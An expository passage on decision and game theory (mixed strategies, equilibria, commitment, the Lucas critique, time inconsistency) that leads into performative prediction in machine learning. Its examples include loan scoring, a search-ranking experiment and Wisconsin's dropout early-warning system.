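What he can do is make his choice unpredictable, even to himself, by leaving it to a weighted die. Game theorists call a probability distribution over one's own acts a *mixed strategy*. To find the right weights, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the pursuer waits at each bridge. His chances of survival are then 1 − p₁ at the safe bridge, 0.9(1 − p₂) at the rocks and 0.8(1 − p₃) at the cobras. If one of these were higher than the others he would go there for certain, and she would want to be there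 to meet him. They can settle down only if all three are equal:

1 − p₁ = 0.9(1 − p₂) = 0.8(1 − p₃), where p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

His own weights, f₁, f₂ and f₃, have to make her equally willing to wait at any bridge. By watching a bridge, she takes away the chance he had of crossing it alive, so these chances must be equal:

f₁ = 0.9f₂ = 0.8f₃, where f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 1

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the solution in fractions of 121:

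| Bridge | Survival if unwatched | Pursuer waits here | Fugitive crosses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 49/121 (0.41) | 36/121 (0.30) |
| Rocks | 0.9 | 41/121 (0.34) | 40/121 (0.33) |
| Cobras | 0.8 | 31/121 (0.26) | 45/121 (0.37) |

He survives with probability 72/121, or about 0.60. If she keeps to her weights, he has that chance at every bridge, so he can't improve it by crossing somewhere else. She can't reduce it either, because it is the same wherever she waits if he keeps to his weights. This makes the pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination in which no player can do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one, if mixed strategies are allowed.

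The fugitive uses the dangerous bridges more often than the safe one. This looks perverse because, when nothing anticipates the chooser, making an option worse is never a reason to choose it more often. But suppose the cobras multiply, so that his chance of crossing their bridge alive falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Solving the equations again shows that he should now cross there nearly half the time, because the pursuer relies on the snakes and waits there with a probability of only 0.03. If his chance there falls below about 0.47, he should stop using that bridge altogether.

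### Does the fugitive maximise expected utility?

When the pursuer uses her equilibrium weights, all three bridges have the same expected utility for him, so maximising expected utility allows him to take any of them and gives him no reason to roll the die. The traditional reason for rolling it, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is security. The weighted die guarantees him an expected utility of 0.60 whatever she does. A fair die guarantees only 0.57, because she could wait at the safe bridge, and a choice she can foresee guarantees nothing.

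*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, argues that rational players have no special need for guarantees. It takes the Bayesian view that players should put probabilities on whatever they are unsure about, including their opponents' acts, and then maximise expected utility. If the fugitive thinks the pursuer is at the safe bridge with probability 0.6, at the rocks with 0.3 and at the cobras with 0.1, his chances of survival at those crossings are 0.40, 0.63 and 0.72 respectively, so he should choose the cobras. In a game he will play only once, his opinions about her character, or about her opinion of him, matter only because they help him predict where she will be. Robert Stalnaker later made the point in general terms, writing that other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, just as natural disasters are, and that games need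 no separate concept of rationality (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015).

The pursuer has already taken up her position when the fugitive steps onto a bridge, and his step doesn't change it. The independence condition therefore holds, as it does for the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and he can use the same probabilities for all three bridges.

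The difficulty is where the fugitive gets his probabilities. In his *Comment* on Kadane and Larkey's paper, the game theorist John Harsanyi complained that they ignore important information: the players are rational and expect each other to be. If the fugitive believes that the pursuer can work out his probabilities, he should expect her to work out that he is heading for the cobras, and then 0.1 is far too low a probability that she will be waiting there. The same problem arises with any probabilities that make one bridge better than the others. Only 0.41, 0.34 and 0.26 avoid it, and they leave him indifferent between the three bridges.

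This suggests another way to understand the equilibrium, which many game theorists now prefer, in which neither player has to choose at random. The 0.41 is the fugitive's probability that the pursuer is at the safe bridge, and the 0.30 is the pursuer's probability that the fugitive will cross there. The equilibrium is then a pair of beliefs that both players can hold while each knows what the other believes.

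Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) derives a kind of equilibrium from expected-utility maximisation. Each state in the model specifies what every player does. The players start with the same probabilities over the states, a *common prior*, and then each receives some private information. If they all maximise expected utility given what they know, they play a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player acts on a signal that may be related to the others' signals, and none expects to gain by ignoring her own.

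In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they get −10. Suppose they agree that a coin toss will decide who swerves. Neither gains by disobeying the coin, and each can expect 0. Without the coin, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred.

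Aumann's result depends heavily on the common prior. Two drivers who start from different probabilities may each be confident that the other will swerve, and both may be maximising expected utility when they collide. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, objects even to the version with a common prior. He argues that in every game with imperfect information some player can't predict the others' strategies from what she privately knows, and concludes that Bayesian rationality is useless for solving games. That conclusion seems too strong as a claim about choice, since a player who can't predict what the others will do may still assign probabilities to it.

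A deeper objection is that such probabilities may not mean what Savage meant by them. Mariotti's *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* (1995) shows that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. Mariotti blames the framework of states and acts itself. To illustrate the problem, suppose we measure the fugitive's probabilities by Savage's method, which is to see which bets he prefers. We offer him a choice between freedom if the pursuer is at the safe bridge and freedom if she is at the rocks. A pursuer who hears about this offer will go to the bridge with the cobras, where he would win neither bet. The offer has changed the game, so his preference between the bets no longer reveals his probabilities in the original one.

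A Bayesian can reply that the fugitive should imagine a bet that the pursuer doesn't know about. This works for a player thinking about his own beliefs, but it doesn't fit the usual assumption in game theory that everyone knows what game they are in. In a later paper, *Decisions in games* (1997), Mariotti argued that games should have a "special exemption" from Bayesian rationality. The exemption seems unnecessary for a player who already has probabilities, because he can maximise with them as usual. But he can't get them the way the farmer gets hers for the weather, because his opponent, unlike the weather, tries to anticipate his choice.

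### How far mutual rationality goes

Players can sometimes work out each other's acts from rationality alone. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim (in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*) and David Pearce independently asked what people could choose if they were all rational, all believed that they were all rational, all believed that they all believed this, and so on. They called a choice *rationalizable* if it is best given some belief about what the others will do, provided that belief includes only choices the others could justify in the same way.

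In the market described earlier, this is enough to determine how much each seller brings. Suppose a second seller arrives, also with 100 units worth 7 each in her workshop, and the price is 10 minus 0.05 for every unit that either of them sells. If her rival brings r units, a seller's best quantity is 30 − r/2, so she will never bring more than 30, even if she expects her rival to bring none. Her rival can work this out, and should then bring at least 15. But against a rival who brings at least 15, it is never worth bringing more than 22.5. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range until only 20 is left, and neither seller needs a record of how the other behaves. Each brings 20 units, the price is 8, and each ends up with 720.

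Tan and Werlang generalised this reasoning in 1988. They treated a game as a decision problem for each player, who is unsure what the others will choose, what the others believe about one another's choices, and so on. Each further level of knowledge about the players' rationality lets the players rule out another round of choices that aren't best responses to any belief about the choices still possible.

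The process often stops early. It rules out none of the three bridges, since each is the best choice for a fugitive with suitable beliefs. It also fails in a cooperative case from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. You and your friend Bob want to meet at a party but can't get in touch. Meeting at party A is worth 3 to each of you, meeting at party B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. Both of you going to A is an equilibrium, and so is both of you going to B.

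Going to B maximises your expected utility if you are more than 60% confident that Bob will go there. He will go if he is more than 60% confident that you will, and he knows that your choice depends on how confident you are about him. Giving A and B equal chances doesn't settle the matter, because A would then be the best choice for both of you, so the chances wouldn't be equal. You might then feel sure of A, but nothing you know rules out that Bob expects to find you at B. All four combinations of choices are rationalizable, including the two in which you miss each other.

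To reach an equilibrium, you and Bob need correct beliefs about where the other is going. Common belief in rationality won't supply these beliefs, and if you already have them, you don't need any opinion about his rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes one source of such beliefs, Thomas Schelling's *focal points*, which are choices that stand out because of shared experience or even their names. Expected-utility calculations can use the fact that a choice stands out, but they can't produce that fact. For example, if the two of you always meet at B, you will probably both go there, even though B is the worse party.

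### Moving first

A player can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing first, where the others can see. Suppose the first seller unloads her goods at dawn and can't take them back. When the second seller arrives, she sees q units on the ground and brings 30 − q/2. The first seller no longer has to wonder what her rival expects of her. She has a response map, and her total is

q[10 − 0.05(q + 30 − q/2)] + 7(100 − q) = 700 + 1.5q − 0.025q²

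which is greatest at q = 30.

| | First seller brings | Second seller brings | Price | First seller's total | Second seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 20 | 20 | 8.00 | 720 | 720 |
| First seller moves visibly | 30 | 15 | 7.75 | 722.50 | 711.25 |

Economists call her a *Stackelberg leader*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in the 1930s. Her advantage depends on being unable to change her mind. Once her rival has brought 15 units, she would do better to sell only 22.5 and take the remaining quarter of her goods home. A rival who suspected she would do this would bring more than 15.

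This is why people sometimes destroy their own options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the conquest of Mexico, Cortez burned his ships so that his outnumbered soldiers had to fight, and he made sure the Aztecs saw the fire. They concluded that a commander who gave up his retreat must have good reason to be confident, and withdrew. Likewise, a driver in Chicken wins if his opponent knows he will never swerve, even if madness is the reason.

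Leading doesn't always help. If the fugitive sets out for a bridge in full view, he dies. He can safely tell the pursuer the weights on his die, since they guarantee him 0.60 whether or not she knows them, but he gains nothing by it. Heller and Winter (2015) note in *Rule Rationality* that the same is true of all games in which the players' payoffs have a constant sum.

When players can see each other's rules of thumb, committing to a rule that ignores information can make them better off. Suppose two players face one of two games with equal probability. In both games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator yields 9.5 in the first game and 8.5 in the second. Players who tell the games apart will defect in the first, so they can average at most 5. They can cooperate throughout and get 9 if each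 visibly follows a rule of treating the games alike, and would defect in both if the other started to distinguish them. Neither has a reason to deviate, because defecting in both games against a cooperator would also average 9. By contrast, free information never lowers the expected utility of the best plan for someone choosing alone.

### When the record describes an old policy

When a government sets policy, it moves first and the public responds. Governments often estimate that response from data gathered under earlier policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas explained why such estimates can be wrong. The statistical relations in economists' models summarise how people behave, which depends partly on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, the relations may change too. This argument is called the *Lucas critique*.

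One of Lucas's examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation:

U = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. For years the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation, actual inflation has varied randomly around that target, and people have come to expect 2%. An economist finds that the data fit U = 6 − 0.5π closely. She advises the government that 6% inflation will reduce unemployment to 3%.

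Unemployment does fall to 3% in the first year, because everyone expected 2% inflation. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation is three times as high as before. New data would fit U = 8 − 0.5π. On that line, it would take 10% inflation to reach 3% unemployment again, and the drop would be just as brief. The economist was right about the effect of surprise inflation, but she mistakenly used data from surprises as a response map for lasting policies. The correct map for a lasting policy has 5% unemployment at every steady rate of inflation.

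Lucas's remedy was to model people's tastes, their technology and the way they form expectations, in the hope that these would not change with policy. A policy maker who knows them can maximise expected utility, as the lone seller could once she used the whole price schedule.

The evidence that this matters in practice is weaker than the example suggests. If the Lucas critique is important for some relation, that relation's coefficients should shift when policy changes. Neil Ericsson and John Irons, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), searched the literature that cites Lucas and found very little evidence of such shifts. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) even found that some models built around expectations were less stable across changes in monetary policy than older models without them.

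These findings have two possible explanations. Jesper Lindé, in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), simulated an economy in which the critique holds and showed that the standard test tends to miss it in samples of realistic length. Glenn Rudebusch (2005) found that in plausible models with forward-looking people, policy changes as large as those in recent American history alter the simple relations only slightly. So an economist can probably rely on an old relation to judge a modest policy change. She has much less reason to rely on it for a policy unlike any in her data, even if its coefficients have been stable in the past.

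### Houses on a flood plain

Even a government that knows exactly how people will respond can have trouble using its knowledge. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). It would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but if houses are there, it is best to protect them.

Suppose 100 families would each gain 3 by living near the river, and each unprotected house would suffer flood damage of 10 on average. Levees for the whole plain cost 500, which the government would pay out of general taxes. If it could convince everyone that it would never build levees, each family would expect 3 − 10 = −7 and stay away, for a total of 0. But if all the families build, the levees save 1,000 for 500, and a government that cares about its citizens will pay for them. The families can foresee this, so they build, and the country is worse off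 by 500 − 300 = 200. (No family can bring this about alone, because levees are worth their cost only for more than 50 houses. Each family's choice also depends on what it expects the others to do, as yours depended on Bob's.)

Kydland and Prescott called this problem *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened and the government's values have not changed. The first seller had the same problem at noon, when she wished she had brought fewer units.

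Bellman's method of choosing what is best from each date onwards doesn't find the better plan here, because families choose where to live by what they expect the government to do. The method worked for the fishing village because the stock of fish depends on past catches and not on expectations about what the village will do next year.

The government therefore does better if it gives up some of its freedom to maximise later. It can ban building on the plain, or adopt a rule against levees that is hard to repeal. Both options have drawbacks. For example, a rule against levees would also stop the government from protecting an old town if the river shifts its course.

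## What happens when a decision rule changes its own data?

Governments change policy rarely, and economists may wait years to see how people respond, but a bank that uses software to score loan applicants can change its scoring rule every month. Each rule affects who gets a loan and at what interest rate, so it also affects the repayment records the bank uses to build its next rule. For example, if a rule marks an applicant as a likely defaulter, the bank may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

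Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proposed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes what it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field. Someone who says "I apologise" is making an apology rather than describing one.

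### Risk, optimum and stable point

A predictive model contains adjustable numbers, written θ, such as the weights a bank gives to income and existing debts. A data point z might be one applicant's details together with whether she repaid. The *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that data point, so it works like negative utility. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, and the best model is the one with the lowest average loss on D, so choosing a model is the same kind of problem as the farmer's choice of crop.

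Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. The average loss of a model on the data it brings about is its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

Changing θ now has two effects, because it changes both the predictions and the data on which they are tested. The performative optimum is therefore the model with the lowest performative risk:

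θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

Here "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. A stable point is here a model with the lowest average loss on the data it has itself produced:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ_PS)

The data in this second formula stay the same while θ varies, so a stable model only has to beat its rivals on its own ground. The usual way to look for one is *repeated risk minimisation*, or retraining. The bank deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the best model for those data, deploys that one, and so on:

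θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₜ)

Because loss is utility with the sign reversed, the performative optimum is the choice with the highest expected utility for an agent who uses the right response map. The theory assumes that this map is fixed, so the same model always produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it also leaves out memory, since people react to each model as if it were the first. Applicants who learned last year how to get approved under the bank's old rule, and still remember how, don't fit this assumption. Some later versions of the theory add a changing state, like the stock of fish in the village's bay. The theory does not assume that the bank knows the map, and a bank that only retrains its model never needs to learn it.

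### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these ideas with an artificial coin. The coin has a label X, either +1 or −1. A forecaster sees the label and gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, but the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ measures the effect of the label, and ε measures the effect of the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

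Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A forecaster who thinks her forecasts have no effect chooses θ = 0.2, so she gives a coin labelled +1 a 70% chance of heads. Her forecast raises the true chance to 74%. She retrains on the resulting data and chooses θ = 0.24, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. Each round sets the new θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of the old one, so θ approaches 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%.

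To find the optimum she needs the performative risk of every θ, which works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

and is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| Model | θ | Forecast for a +1 coin | True chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.240 | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 0.248 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 0.1877 |
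| Stable point | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The best forecast is wrong by nearly seven percentage points because an exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from even odds, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. At the stable point, the whole loss of 0.1875 comes from the coin's randomness. At the optimum, randomness accounts for 0.1789 and the exaggeration adds only 0.0044.

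Retraining would remove this advantage. A forecaster at the optimum sees heads 76.7% of the time and calculates that lowering θ to 0.267 would cut her loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. When she lowers θ, the coin becomes more random and her loss rises to 0.1860. Her calculation was correct for the data she had, but she had collected those data under the old θ.

### When retraining settles

Retraining settled quickly here because the forecast affected the coin only mildly. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle, using three numbers that each limit one step from the old model to the new.

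*Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data distribution D(θ) can move to at most ε for each unit of change in the model θ. This movement is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were heaps of soil. *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with θ, can change to at most β for each unit of change in a data point or in θ. *Strong convexity*, γ, requires the loss to curve upwards, so that its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ. The average loss then has a single lowest point, and changing the slope by β moves that point by at most β/γ.

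So if the old model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the slope changes by at most εβ, and the new best model moves by at most εβ/γ. Writing G(θ) for the model that retraining produces from the data of model θ, this is

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is less than 1. Any two starting models then get closer together in every round, and retraining converges to a single stable point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance from the stable point shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

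If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app tells drivers the probability that a road will jam. If the forecast is at least one half, they all avoid the road and it stays clear, but if it is lower, they all take the road and it jams. An app that retrains on yesterday's traffic will alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 indefinitely. No forecast is a stable point, because at one half the smallest change in the forecast can change every driver's choice, and no value of ε can bound that response.

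When the loss is linear in θ, even a tiny response can make the best choice jump from one extreme to the other, as it did for the lone seller. Perdomo and colleagues give such an example, in which retraining alternates forever however small ε is. They also show that retraining can fail to converge when ε is at least γ/β, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

These results assume that the forecaster sees the whole distribution in each round. If the forecaster sees only a sample, retraining still gets close to the stable point with high probability when ε is below γ/(2β), but the sample size used in the proof grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each data point. With dozens of measurements, retraining would be practical only if it needed far less data than the proof requires.

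### Settling in the wrong place

Perdomo and colleagues also give a limit on how far a stable point can be from an optimum. If the loss is strongly convex, and moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

For the coin, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the theorem's limit on the distance is 0.4. The actual distance is only 0.083.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed problems in which the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges, but the only stable point is the worst choice available.

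A bus company runs θ buses an hour, up to 10, at a cost of θ²/2. Each bus takes 0.75θ in fares, because more people rely on a frequent service. The company's profit is 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ², so it should run all 10 buses and earn 25. But suppose it assumes that fares per bus don't depend on how many buses it runs. If each bus takes z, profit appears to be θz − θ²/2, which is greatest when θ equals z. With 10 buses running, each takes 7.5, so the company cuts the service to 7.5 buses an hour. Fares then fall to about 5.6 per bus, and it cuts the service again.

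The company's profit falls from 25 to 14.1 to 7.9 and on towards zero, and it ends up running no buses. Each cut in service would have raised profit if the fares per bus had stayed the same. Once the company has closed, it collects no fares and has no reason to start again, so closing is a stable point, even though it is the least profitable level of service the company could choose.

In this example β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. The limit on distance also applies, but with L at 10 it comes to 15, which is more than the distance between running no buses and running all of them. If ε were below 0.5, the buses would lose money at every level of service, so closing would be right. If ε were above 1, retraining would expand the service. When ε is between 0.5 and 1 (in general, between γ/(2β) and γ/β), retraining reliably leads to the worst outcome.

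Miller and colleagues also prove that the performative risk is convex when the data's sensitivity to the decision rule is below γ/(2β) and the distribution map meets a further condition. A search for the optimum then can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the optimum, though it still needs information about how the data respond.

### Applicants who know the rule

*Strategic classification* is the study of cases where people change their data to get a better result from a model. Podimata (2025) reviews this work in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and describes the standard model as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing that move. For example, a bank announces a rule, applicants see it, and each applicant changes her details if the gain is worth the effort or expense.

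Suppose a bank scores loan applicants out of 100, and only those whose original score is 60 or more will repay. Each applicant can raise her score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, and will do so if it gets her a loan. If the bank lends to everyone who scores 60 or more, it will lend to people whose original scores were as low as 50. If it sets the cut-off at 70, only people with original scores of 60 or more can reach it, so the bank lends to exactly those who will repay.

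A cut-off of 70 is therefore a performative optimum. In strategic classification, a performative optimum is the same as the leader's best move in the Stackelberg game, because D(θ) already includes the applicants' best replies. The cut-off disadvantages applicants with honest scores between 60 and 70, who would repay but must now inflate their scores to get a loan. The bank may also be tempted to lower it, because nobody now presents a score between 60 and 70, and so a cut-off of 65 looks equally accurate on the bank's current data. If the bank adopts 65, people with honest scores from 55 upwards will start getting loans.

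Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining in this setting with public credit records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The records included ten features of each person, and borrowers could manipulate three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. Each borrower weighed a lower predicted risk of default against a penalty for changing her features, equal to the squared size of the change divided by 2ε. Her best response was to change each of the three features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the bank's weight on that feature. A larger ε makes the penalty smaller, so borrowers change their features more and the feedback is stronger.

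The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no result. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε but failed to settle for large ones. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was low enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. At ε = 80, the experiment measured how much each retraining improved the risk and how much the risk then changed when borrowers reacted. A slower method, which adjusts the model by one small step at a time, also settled for small values of ε, although none of the values met the condition in the theorem for that method. Failing to meet a theorem's condition is therefore weak evidence that retraining will fail in a given case.

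The simulation used real credit records but invented the borrowers' reactions, assuming that everyone responds perfectly and nobody's chance of default changes. Podimata notes that most of the literature also assumes that people know the rule, and that in reality they seldom know all of it. Some responses are also improvements. Changing school to get a better class ranking leaves a pupil no better prepared for university, but studying more does prepare them better. A rule that rewards studying therefore changes the outcome as well as the measurements, and a university that tried to suppress every response would discourage the applicants it wants.

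### How much search results steer clicks

To measure a real response, someone has to change the rule and see what people do. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment that did this for online search. The experiment relates to a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own shopping service over rivals in search results. One question in the case was how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

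They measured what they call *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. If a₀ is the current arrangement, A a set of alternatives and z(a, q) the behaviour that follows query q under arrangement a, then

PP = max over a in A of the average over q of E|z(a, q) − z(a₀, q)|

In this experiment z records whether the user clicks on the result that Google would normally put first.

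The researchers didn't need Google's cooperation because they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged the page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, it chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. Over five months, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while still conscious of taking part.

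The usual first result received 43% of clicks in first place and 24% when the extension moved it to second, a drop of 44%. In third place, it lost more than half of its clicks. The drop was larger when the page also had advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension could hide these but not add them, so the researchers compared pages where it had hidden them with pages where they remained. The first result lost 66% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place and left the advertisements and boxes visible. That figure comes from searches where Google showed a shopping box, which were only 3.2% of the total.

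Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried were close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, its data would support Google's order if it showed that order, but would also support an order with the first two results swapped if it showed that one instead. The experiment suggests that Google's order is better than the others, because the usual first result drew more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did there. Click records from Google's order alone could not have shown this.

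These figures should be applied with caution because the researchers recruited participants personally and made changes small enough to go unnoticed. The European Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. If a search engine always put worse results first, it might lose its users' trust, and the first place would then attract fewer clicks. The measured response is therefore a poor guide to the effects of large or lasting changes, though a good one for small changes, as was the case with the economist's old relation between inflation and unemployment.

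### Predictions that ought to fail

A forecast can also change events when people act on it on someone else's behalf. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, contrasts two uses of prediction in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient has a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and she may die as a result, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. A forecast that a patient has a high chance of returning to hospital after discharge can be self-negating, because staff may respond by arranging extra care that keeps her well.

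Schools that predict which pupils will drop out want the second kind. In 2012, Wisconsin's education department introduced a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil to label their risk low, moderate or high. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined its results for about 215,000 pupils in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The labels did sort pupils by risk. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group.

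These figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone, because high-risk pupils were less likely to graduate to begin with. To separate the effect of the label from the risk itself, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the system's cut-off. These pupils had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but those on one side were labelled high-risk and those on the other moderate-risk. Any jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off is therefore likely to come from the label. This method is called *regression discontinuity*.

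Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the cut-off, a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the data are too noisy to show whether the label had any effect. For a moderate label compared with a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of about 5 points would be valuable if real, since it is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school with a fairly low graduation rate and one with a fairly high rate.

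It is also unclear how schools responded to the label. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. A label might have led to tutoring in one school and nothing in another. The 4.8 points would then be an average over many responses, and a poor predictor of what would happen if the schools changed their methods. One in ten of the state's dropouts came from five schools, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have chosen pupils for help just as well using only facts about their schools and districts.

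Retraining could undo the benefit of the warnings even if they work. The department built new models every year from earlier cohorts whose results it knew. If a warning leads a school to help a pupil who would otherwise have dropped out, later models will learn from her graduation that pupils like her are fairly safe. Schools may then stop helping such pupils, who will begin to drop out again.

The deeper problem is that schools want fewer pupils to drop out, not more accurate predictions. A school could make its warnings more accurate by refusing to help anyone it had warned. Fybish and Susnjak describe a disagreement between people who welcome predictions' power to improve outcomes and people who want to counteract it to keep models accurate. In expected-utility terms, the answer depends on the loss. If the loss measures prediction error, the performative optimum may be a model that makes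 pupils' futures predictable. When the loss instead counts dropouts and the cost of helping pupils, the optimum is the model with the best results for its cost, even if many of its warnings prove false.

### Is equilibrium the right goal?

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to any search for stable points. They have worked with governments on predictive models, and argue that the right response to performativity is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". In their view, a model, the staff who use it and the population it affects all change together, so the best choice changes while the institution is looking for it. They recommend asking instead whether a model does better than the institution's current practice. For example, they cite a system meant to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial,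 which was compared with the rule court services already used to set priorities.

Reaching equilibrium is no achievement in itself, as the bus company shows. But the performative optimum needn't be an equilibrium, and in the coin example retraining would move away from it. Comparing a new model with current practice also means comparing the consequences of two options, including the response each produces. An institution that makes this comparison is still using the distribution map, but it needs to know only two points on it. Relying on those two is sensible when it can't explore the rest.

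Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stable points also have a practical advantage, because an institution can check whether its model is stable using only the data from that model. To check that the model is optimal, it would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that other model would itself produce. Stability is therefore reasonable to look for if the feedback is weak enough for the stable point to be close to the optimum, and if no more effort is wasted on retraining once the model gets there.

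The objection is strongest when the response changes. A point is stable only for a particular distribution map, and the theorems assume that the map stays the same during retraining. That assumption is more realistic when each round is short. A search engine can collect millions of clicks before its users' habits change much. In Wisconsin, the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 used cohorts no more recent than 2015–16, because the state had to wait for pupils to finish school. A round of feedback took about five years. The system ran until 2023, long enough for about two rounds, and in that time schools could change their staff, their budgets and what they did with a warning.

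## Can the environment's response be learned?

Wisconsin learned little from two rounds of feedback, but two can be enough for the lone seller in the local market. Suppose she knows that the price falls in a straight line as she brings more units, but not how steeply. One week she brings 20 units and gets 9 for each. The next week she brings 60 and gets 7. The 40 extra units lowered the price by 2, so each unit lowers it by 0.05 from a starting price of 10. She now knows the price at every quantity and can work out that her best quantity is 30.

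The trials that teach her this also reduce her total. When she brings q units, it falls short of the best possible 745 by 0.05(q − 30)², which is 5 in the first week, at 20 units, and 45 in the second, at 60. Whether the second trial is worthwhile depends on how long she will stay in business. She loses 40 more in that week than she would by bringing 20 again, but she then gains 5 a week by bringing 30 instead of 20, so she recovers the loss in eight weeks.

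She has to disturb the market noticeably to learn how it responds. Trying 22 units instead of 60 would cost much less, and it would reveal the slope just as well if the price depended only on her quantity. But suppose chance typically moves each week's price by about 0.1. Her estimate of the slope will then typically be wrong by 0.0035 if she compares 20 units with 60, and by 0.07, more than the slope itself, if she compares 20 with 22.

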